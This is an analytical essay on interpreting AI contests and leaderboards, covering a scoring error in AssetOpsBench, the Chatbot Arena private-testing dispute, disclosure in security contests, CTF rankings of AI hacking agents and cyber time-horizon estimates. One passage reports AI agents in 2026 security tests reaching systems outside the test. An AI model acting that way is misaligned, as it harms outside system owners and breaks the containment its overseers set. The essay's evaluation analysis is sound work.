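Entrants in the AssetOpsBench challenge, held with the 2025 CODS data-science conference in India, improved AI agents that answer questions about industrial equipment. A typical question was which faults in a cooling machine a particular sensor could detect. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) are unusually frank about what went wrong.

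The contest had two tracks. In the planning track, entrants changed the instructions and code that break a question into steps. In the execution track, they changed how the system carries out those steps. Everyone used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. Of the 149 teams that registered, 24 scored above zero on the public board, and 11 entered both tracks and received a final rank.

Each track had 11 public questions and 11 hidden ones, and entrants saw neither set. After each submission, they got a total score and a report on which answers had failed and how. Each answer either passed or failed, and each question was worth about 9 points.

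The planning leaderboard stopped separating the top teams at a score well below 100%. Four of the 20 teams tied for first place at 72.73%, or 8 questions out of 11. One submission with that score was equivalent to the organisers' starter template, while another used instructions about twelve times as long. The longer one did better on the hidden questions, but only by one question (63.64% to 54.55%).

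| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Distinct public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.03% | 54.55% |
| Average hidden score | 42.73% | 53.15% |
| Correlation between public and hidden ranks | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 places | 9 places |

There may have been a moderate correlation between public execution scores and hidden performance that the contest, with only 13 teams, was too small to detect. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.45, so Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the public scores gave no information about hidden performance is a little too strong.

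The tests were also very short. If an agent can answer 60% of such questions in the long run, its score on 11 of them has a standard error of about 15 points. The public leader in execution fell from 72.73% to 45.45%, a difference of three questions, and two other teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%, a difference of two questions each.

Patel and colleagues describe the hidden questions as coming from "unseen asset classes", but the questions in their appendix are about the same kind of cooling machine. Some public and hidden questions are almost identical. One public question asks for a summary of a machine's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart asks about the first week of that month. The contest therefore provides little evidence of how the agents would cope with unfamiliar equipment, and chance better explains most of the reordering.

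### A scoring mistake that could have changed the winner

The organisers calculated each track's score as

0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × *t-match*

where *t-match* was meant to reward semantic agreement. The final score gave planning a weight of 0.4 and execution 0.6. But the public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, while *t-match* ran from 0 to 1. A component that was supposed to count for a tenth of the score never added more than 0.05 points.

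Smart Maintenance Crew won with 57.002 points, ahead of WaterLevel with 56.775. WaterLevel would have won if the organisers had either counted the two tracks equally or put *t-match* on the same scale as the other scores. The change of scale would also have swapped third and fourth place. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in 44%. Some of the combinations were extreme, but with a lead of 0.227 points, the result was bound to be sensitive to the scoring method.

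The formula also gave the public score twice the weight of the hidden one, although teams had weeks to tune their systems to the public score. On hidden scores alone, Smart Maintenance Crew would have had about 45 points and BlueCube, which came fourth, would have had 60. With so few questions, chance could easily explain BlueCube's lead too.

Patel and colleagues also read the code. In the execution track, the best submissions added guardrails that chose between candidate answers, cleaned up the output, limited how much text the model had to handle, and fell back on something simpler when a step failed. Four patterns of this kind covered 88% of the execution code they examined. The most common, found in 29%, was to catch an error and continue with partial results.

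Guardrails are an improvement for a company that wants a dependable tool. They are less interesting to someone looking for new ways to build agents, but the rules did not let entrants change the model or the specialised agents it called, so they had limited room to try new designs.

An organiser could have found the scale error in an afternoon by scoring a few invented teams and checking that each component changed the total by the intended amount. Adding questions to each test would have helped even more. Cutting the standard error from 15 points to 5 would have taken about 100 questions per test instead of 11.

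### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard with no end date. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. Because the requests are always new, nobody can memorise the answers, but developers can still learn what voters like.

Singh, Nan and colleagues studied two million votes and 243 models, and argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) that the site favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the board and had complained to the operators about how rarely visitors saw them.

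*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly criticized private testing. Developers could enter several versions of an unreleased model under false names, see the ratings, and release only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The Google count is a revised figure; The Logic reports that Cohere's research group corrected its numbers. The paper's later conference version reports that one company tested 27 variants and then released a model that entered the board in second place.

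Picking the highest-rated of many variants raises a rating in two ways. That variant has probably had a lucky run of votes, and some variants also please voters more than others.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. The revised paper gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although one of its summaries still says 100 points from testing ten variants. The operators objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation drew ratings from bell curves, so the result depended entirely on their width. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new votes come in.

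The operators are roughly right about the effect of luck alone. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model on the site twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. As the operators pointed out, the margins of error overlap, so the difference is just noise. But a developer allowed to choose between the two scores can still benefit from that noise until enough new votes arrive.

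Real differences between variants don't disappear with more votes. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, both plausible candidates for release, the versions were rated 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them. The operators see nothing wrong with choosing the better version. The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers meet people's preferences. Choosing this way is reasonable if the public gets the same model and every developer has the same chance to test. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories.

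With Llama 4, the public got a different model from the one Meta entered on the leaderboard. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. They then added the version that people could download. They also defended their rules, saying they published scores only for models that the developer released. This reply disappointed Willison, and it doesn't answer the complaint, because the developer decides which model to release after seeing the scores.

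### Unequal access to the votes

Developers also receive the requests that visitors type, which are useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from either company took part in 34% of all votes, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka. The operators had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but had officially listed only 47 as retired.

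Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training versions of one model with different amounts of it. When the share of Arena data in the training mix rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data helped little on other tasks, which suggests that the model had learned the Arena's style more than any general skill.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, so it can't show how human voters would respond. Singh and colleagues noted that ArenaHard and Arena scores are 98.6% correlated. But this doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters as with the AI judge, so the experiment is good evidence that the data helps but not a reliable way to estimate how many rating points it adds.

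The operators also denied favouritism. They said that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, that large companies simply build more models, and that their rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* did mention anonymous testing, but a written rule is less useful to a small laboratory that doesn't realise it is allowed to test a dozen variants at once.

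### What Arena changed

The operators revised their policy several times after the dispute. LMArena (2025) stated that developers may test multiple variants, and began marking a model's score as preliminary if the votes were cast before its release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires developers whose models appear on the board shortly before general release to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. Arena removes the score if the released model is different.

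| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted: the developer gets the results privately |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed number, only the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more for new or leading models |
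| List every model that has been retired | Adopted |

These changes deal fairly well with luck and with the substitution in the Llama 4 case, but they don't stop a developer from trying thirty variants and releasing the one that voters like best. A high rating is therefore evidence that people on the site prefer the model's answers, but the developer's other models, or its next one, may not do as well.

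Arena has commercial reasons to keep developers happy. Arena (2026) reports annualized revenue of $100 million. Private tests can also be good advertising. An anonymous image model that appeared in August 2025 quickly became the most voted-on in the site's history, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026), and two weeks later Google released it under its own name.

### Deciding what to disclose

In a security contest, publishing detailed results may help attackers. Organisers should decide what they will publish before anyone enters, because a winner who has just broken into a popular product will want to announce it, while the product's owner will want to keep it quiet.

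Whether to publish something depends mainly on how much it would add to what attackers can already do. Publishing a score adds very little, and it lets defenders know that they need to prepare. Whether to publish the harness is harder to decide. If a competent engineer could rebuild it in a couple of days, as with the one built in 17 hours at AI vs. Humans, keeping it secret only makes the result harder to check. A harness that took months to build and finds flaws in live systems would help an attacker more, and the organiser might show it only to the model's developer, a government evaluator and a few independent reviewers.

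Real software flaws need more care than ones planted for a competition. The usual practice is to report a real flaw privately to the software's maintainers and agree on a date for publishing the details, because some maintainers would otherwise never fix it. Organizers can publish the number of real flaws found without waiting for the repairs, as DARPA did in the AI Cyber Challenge.

| Material | When to publish it |
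|---|---|
| Rules, scores, budgets and numbers of tasks solved | Immediately |
| Solutions to invented puzzles | After the deadline, except for tasks that the organiser wants to use again |
| Logs of what the systems did | After removing passwords, personal data and unrepaired flaws |
| A powerful attack harness | After review, or only to people who need to check it |
| Details of a real flaw | After the repair, or on the agreed date |
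| A working attack on equipment that owners rarely update | Much later, or never |

A live scoreboard can reveal too much. If it shows that a team has just broken into a particular router, everyone watching knows that the router has a flaw and roughly how long it took to find. The board can instead show points without naming the target. A repair can also reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Maintainers therefore need time to get the update to users before anyone explains what it fixes.

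Delaying a report makes it harder to check who won. In the meantime, the entrant can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, a short code calculated from its text. The code doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the report comes out, anyone can recalculate it to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the flaw was real, so at least one independent judge still has to reproduce the attack in private.

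In several security tests in 2026, AI agents reached systems outside the test, so organisers must check that a contest is isolated before it starts and while it runs. They should also decide in advance who can stop the contest and whom to notify if an outside system is affected. They should tell that system's owner directly, before the result appears on any leaderboard.

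## Reading capability from a ranking

People who had no part in a contest use its public leaderboard to judge what a technology can do. They should look at the individual tasks before the ranks, because a rank depends on the strength of the field, the rules and luck as well as the entrant's ability.

### What a success or a failure proves

If a system captures a flag and the answer hadn't leaked, it can solve that challenge under the conditions of the contest, including the harness, the time, the budget and any human help. Later failures don't change that. A failure shows only that these entrants didn't solve the task on this occasion.

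The startup agent CAI came 859th in Cyber Apocalypse, but Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cybersecurity AI* that they ran it for only the first three hours of a contest that lasted days. It was 22nd when they stopped it. The 20 challenges it solved are solid evidence of what it could do, but the other 42 are almost no evidence of what it couldn't do, since it may never have tried many of them.

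The same developers also count projected successes. CAI joined the 64-day UWSP Pointer Overflow contest near the end and finished 21st of 635 teams with 11,500 points. They project that about 48 more hours would have brought it to the maximum of 16,000. But CAI solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours and only about 14 in the next 15 hours of running time. Its pace had already dropped from about five an hour to one, probably because it had run out of easy challenges.

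Tang shows how much a failure can depend on the harness. At a live university contest with 17 new challenges, the researchers ran three models in four harnesses:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Someone who tested Sonnet 4.5 with only the Cybench agent would have concluded that it could solve only three of the challenges. Haiku 3.5 solved no more than three in any harness, so its failures are better evidence of a limit in the model. Failures become more informative as more people make serious attempts in different ways.

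The logs can also show why a system failed. One of the proprietary agent's five unsolved challenges was a program that opened a window for entering a password. The agent's machine had no display, and the agent spent its whole budget trying to make the program run. When the developers returned to the challenge, a person told the agent to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look at more of the program. The agent then found the flag. With similar help it solved one more challenge, which would have raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700 points and its place from second to first.

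### Top 5% of what?

Palisade's two contests show how much a percentile depends on which teams count:

| Contest | Place of the best AI agent | Among registered teams | Among teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 20th | Top 5% of 403 | Top 13% of 158 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | Top 11% of 8,129 | Top 21% of 3,994 |

Petrov and Volkov give both figures, but headlines usually report only one. Counting every registered team makes the AI look too strong, because some of those teams never opened a challenge. Counting only the teams that solved something makes it look too weak, because that leaves out teams that tried and failed. The fairest denominator is the number of teams that made a real attempt, but organisers seldom publish it.

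A comparison can also set the best entrants on one side against a wider group on the other. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that AI teams in AI vs. Humans solved 95% of the challenges, compared with 71% for top human teams. The 95% is the score of the best agents, but the 71% must be an average over a wider group, because nineteen human teams solved all 20 challenges.

An early place can look much better than the final one, as it did for Claude at the Airbnb contest. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say CAI outperformed 99.7% of teams in Cyber Apocalypse, based on its place after three hours, when many of the 8,129 teams had presumably not started. Their average of 99% over five contests uses CAI's best place at any point in each. In an industrial security contest run by the company Dragos, CAI was first after seven hours and sixth at the end. The developers attribute the drop to pausing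 CAI at the halfway point, but it had scored nothing for almost four hours before the pause. CAI's final places in the five contests ranged from first to roughly the top 13%.

### How much of a win is luck

The winner of a close contest will usually score lower in a rerun, even if its ability hasn't changed. Suppose ten entrants attempt 50 tasks, and their true success rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Luck adds a standard deviation of about 7 points to each score, because √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069. The observed scores therefore have a standard deviation of √(3² + 6.9²), or about 7.5 points, and the best of the ten will score about 72% on average.

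To predict that entrant's score on 50 new tasks of the same kind, we keep only the part of its lead that reflects ability:

expected new score = average + *r* × (old score − average)

where *r* is the variance in ability divided by the total variance. Here *r* = 9 / (9 + 48) = 0.16, so the winner keeps only a sixth of its lead:

| | Close field | Widely spread field |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true ability | 3 points | 15 points |
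| Winner's expected score | 72% | 85% |
| The same entrant's expected score on new tasks | 62% | 81% |

In the close field, most of the winner's lead was luck, so if a company buys the winning system because it scored 72%, the system will probably perform worse than that.

Readers who have the full table of results can check how secure a rank is by resampling the tasks:

1. List which entrant solved which task.
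2. Draw tasks at random from the list until there are as many as the contest had. Put each one back after drawing it, so some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
3. Rank the entrants on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of an entrant's ranks is the interval for its rank.

Suppose A solved 14 of 20 tasks and B solved 12. A solved four tasks that B didn't, and B solved two that A didn't. In the resampled contests, A finishes ahead about 73% of the time, B about 15%, and they tie in the rest. A is probably better, but a different set of 20 tasks could easily have put B first.

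Resampling can't show how entrants would do on tasks the contest didn't include. In Tang's results, the proprietary agent and Claude Code got the same scores with Sonnet 4.5 in every category except web challenges, where the proprietary agent solved one more. If they otherwise solved the same challenges, Claude Code can never finish ahead in a resampled contest. The proprietary agent leads whenever the draw includes that web challenge, which happens 64% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Claude Code could still be the better agent. For the same reason, an entrant that solved every challenge gets a perfect score in every resample.

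Some contests award several flags for one challenge. Those flags usually depend on each other, so resampling should draw whole challenges rather than individual flags. Resampling accounts only for chance in the organiser's choice of tasks. An AI system may also solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so its developer should repeat the runs as well.

### NeuroGrid

After checking the AI's score, a reader should check the people it was compared with. In November 2025, Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams with AI agents. It presents the results in Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*:

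| | Human-only teams | AI-assisted teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1,337 | 156 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 958 | 120 |
| Solved at least one | 441 | 87 |
| Average solve rate of teams that solved at least one | 16% | 27% |
| Most challenges solved by one team | 36 | 32 |

Hack The Box's main finding is that the AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of the human-only teams. The ratio fell to 2.84 among the top 25% of teams, 2.3 among the top 10% and 1.69 among the top 5%.

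The 3.2 depends partly on how the results were averaged. Hack The Box divided the AI solve rate by the human one for each challenge, then averaged the 36 ratios. This stops the most popular challenges from dominating, but it exaggerates differences. Suppose AI teams do twice as well as people on one challenge and half as well on another. The average ratio is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25, which makes AI look 25% better, but dividing the human rates by the AI rates also gives 1.25 and makes people look 25% better. A simpler method is to compare the average share of challenges that each group solved. From the table, that share was about 20% for AI-assisted teams that attempted anything and 7% for human-only teams, a ratio of about 2.7. Among teams that solved something, the ratio was 1.7.

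All these ratios favour the AI-assisted teams, but they don't show that AI caused the difference. Teams chose which version of the contest to enter. Setting up an agent takes programming skill and some commitment, while anyone curious could join the human version. More than half of the human teams that attempted a challenge solved none. The ratio shrank among stronger teams, which we would expect if casual entrants account for much of the 3.2 ratio. But we would also expect it if AI helps weak players most, and the results can't separate these explanations.

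NeuroGrid also didn't compare AI alone with people, because people supervised the agents. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025), who came fifth among the AI teams, says no challenge was solved by hand. But 0ca restarted agents, urged them on when they gave up, and went through five setups during the contest. One setup, which was more interactive and had a person in the loop, solved five challenges. Another, OpenAI's Codex, solved two of the hard ones, and 0ca tried it only on the last day. The result therefore also depended on one person's persistence and budget. Some "human-only" players may also have used a chatbot, which is hard to prevent in an online contest.

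The best totals, 36 for people and 32 for AI, are not a fair comparison either, because there were eight times as many human teams. By the earlier bell-curve model, the best of 958 teams would score about 82 on average and the best of 120 about 76, even if the two groups were equally able. A human team did solve all 36 challenges, so the whole set was solvable. Together, the AI teams solved all but three, two of which involved taking control of a program by corrupting its memory. 0ca suspects that agents struggle with such tasks because debugging tools fill the model's context window with output. If that is right, better tools might have been enough for AI teams to solve those two.

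Speed comparisons have similar problems. Hack The Box says that, by median time, AI-assisted teams were 1.4 times as fast overall and about four times as fast among the top 5%. Help Net Security reports that across all solving teams they were marginally slower on average. Both can be true if a few AI-assisted teams took a very long time, which would raise the average but barely change the median. The medians also include only teams that solved the challenge, so a team that gave up after two days doesn't count as slow.

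Hack The Box, which sells security training, uses these results to give hiring advice. It treats the figure for all teams as the effect of AI on people early in their careers, the figure for the top 25% as the effect on mid-career people, and the figure for the top 5% as the effect on elite professionals. But an experienced professional who played for only an hour can also rank low. To measure the effect of AI, an organiser would have to sign teams up first and then randomly choose which ones may use it, much as the Mexican software contest assigned its prizes.

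### When the human baseline uses AI

By 2026, the human results in some contests no longer showed how well people perform without AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, an annual contest for companies' security teams, had an account for an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75.

Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents. Hack The Box told ITPro that its findings don't establish that AI made teams perform better (*Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*, 2026). Agents submitted only 4.2% of the flags, and 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active. But the 4.2% is a minimum for AI's contribution, because a flag counted as human if a player pasted the challenge into a chatbot and submitted the answer under their own name.

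The contest's results changed a great deal over three years:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from the start until half of all solves had arrived | 26.1 | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| Teams that solved everything | 2 | 3 | 15 |

Hack The Box suggests that AI is a leading cause of the faster solving, along with better preparation and reusable tools, but warns that the challenges and competitors also changed. The two improvements seem to have had different causes, since about 80% of the fall in solving time came between 2024 and 2025, while nearly all the rise in complete solutions came a year later. Adding easy challenges would also make the halfway point come earlier without anyone getting faster.

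People were getting faster at hacking challenges before they had language models. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) analyses how long the first player took to break into each of 423 practice machines that Hack The Box released between 2017 and 2025. These times fell by about 16% a year, with a further drop after language models arrived. At 16% a year, a challenge that took the fastest player an hour in 2017 would take about 15 minutes eight years later.

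A rank of 50th in 2026 is therefore probably a better performance than 50th in 2024, and an AI system that never changed would fall in the ranking. Anyone comparing years needs a fixed reference, such as the older programs that CASP reruns. Organisers should also record how the human teams used AI. Tang's university contest gave players an AI assistant that logged their conversations. In those logs, novices often wrote poor instructions, which helps explain why autonomous agents beat most of the human teams there.

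### Time horizons from solving times

Solving times can be used to measure capability in a way that doesn't depend on who else competed. One such measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, developed the method for software tasks, and Petrov and Volkov applied it to Cyber Apocalypse.

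They needed two facts about each challenge, which were how long people took to solve it and whether the AI succeeded. They then fitted a curve to the results. One common way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of one hour and *b* = 1, the system would solve 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

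Their estimate for early 2025 was about one hour. AI vs. Humans couldn't have provided an estimate, because the best agents failed only one challenge there. The one-hour estimate is probably too low, because many of the failures had little to do with how long the tasks were. CAI's developers had stopped it after three hours, and Palisade's own agents couldn't properly reach the remote machines that most of the challenges required.

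The horizon also depends on whose times are used as the human baseline. If everyone in the baseline took twice as long, the horizon would double, even though the AI had solved the same tasks. Petrov and Volkov recalculated it using the times of larger and smaller groups of top teams, and the results stayed within the same order of magnitude. Their wording is confusing, though, because they attribute the hour to a median participant, while the label on the graph behind it refers to the top 1% of human teams.

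A separate estimate from the same period was ten times lower. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, combined five sets of tasks, from commands that take a second to CTF challenges that take hours. A later post, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), gives the resulting horizon as six minutes and notes that each model had only one attempt per task. For some of the CTF challenges, the human time was that of the fastest team, and these times also guided estimates for others. In a discussion of the work, Peters agreed that using the fastest times might explain much of the low result. The gap between fast and typical teams can be large enough. On Empties, the cryptography challenge that GPT-5 solved, the median team took 14 times as long as the fastest, although the median included sleep and other work.

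Later studies have used better data on how long tasks take people. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a 2026 study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours. Both models are older than the two Astra models that broke into AISI's hardened network.

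The two studies used different tasks and different experts, so the rise from one hour to three in about a year may not show a true tripling. Some evaluators also use a stricter threshold. AISI reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which on the curve above would be 15 minutes for a system with a 50% horizon of an hour. It timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on their estimates for the others. It also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do.

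### Ability profiles from the Melting Pot contest

A contest can also show what kinds of task an entrant is good at, if the organiser records what each task requires. The Melting Pot contest tested how well AI agents cooperate in simulated worlds. Each of its 23 teams could submit up to three entries, which the organisers ran in 51 situations the teams hadn't seen. The organisers had also recorded which of 16 demands each situation made, such as following a convention or returning a favour.

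In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used these notes to work out a profile for each entry. The profile gives the entry an ability between 0 and 1 for each of the seven demands they kept. To predict the entry's score in a given situation, they multiplied seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the entry's ability if the situation makes that demand, or a single base rate if it doesn't.

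Suppose entry A has a base rate of 0.95 but an ability of only 0.5 at returning favours, while entry B has a base rate of 0.9 and an ability of 0.8:

| Situation | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes none of the seven demands | 0.95⁷ = 0.70 | 0.9⁷ = 0.48 |
| Requires only returning favours | 0.95⁶ × 0.5 = 0.37 | 0.9⁶ × 0.8 = 0.43 |

B cooperates better, but A will win the contest if enough of the situations make no such demand.

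Tešić and colleagues found something like this in the real results. The higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones were better at following conventions and returning favours. According to the organisers, the winner had written fixed rules for each world. The ranking was therefore a poor guide to which agents cooperated best, which the contest was meant to measure.

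The profiles are rough. Two of the original demands, teaching and punishing bad behaviour, always occurred together, so a high "teaching" ability could equally reflect skill at punishing. Tešić and colleagues also dropped every demand that wasn't associated with lower scores and left the differences between the worlds out of the model. An entry that did badly in one world for an unrelated reason may therefore appear to lack whatever ability that world required.

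Organisers of other contests could collect the same information with little effort by labelling each task before the start. In a CTF, the labels might record whether a challenge needs a remote machine, a graphical display or several hours of continuous work. Organisers should vary these features independently, because no later analysis can separate the effects of two features that always appear together.

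### Carrying a result over to real work

A contest result helps predict performance at work only if the conditions are similar, and differences can make the contest either easier or harder than the work. AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage logins. Help Net Security lists other differences. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. Both choices made the attack easier than it would be for someone using the public version of the model against a company with that protection. But the attack was harder in another way, because the network had no real users to deceive and no neglected old systems, which often give attackers a way in. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber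 Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Real jobs also have several stages, and a system has to get through all of them. Another paper titled *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) measured this in 46 runs of attack-and-defence contests. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate was 17–43% for getting into the target, but only 0.4–11% for taking full control of it. One agent found a way to gain more control but captured no flag. Each run lasted 15 minutes, so agents might have got much further in longer runs. It still matters whether a published success rate covers the whole job or one step, because a system that completes each of five steps 80% of the time finishes all five only 33% of the time.

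Contests can also check answers immediately, which employers can rarely do. A CTF server rejects a wrong flag within a second, but somebody has to investigate every false report of a flaw in a company's software. The cost of using an AI system therefore includes the time people spend checking its work and restarting it when it crashes, as several systems did in the AI Cyber Challenge.

The most direct evidence comes from testing the system on the work itself. A company worried about attacks could run the system against a copy of its own network, with its usual security staff responding, and record how often the system succeeds, how soon the staff notice, and what each run costs. It should do this many times, because even if ten runs all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.
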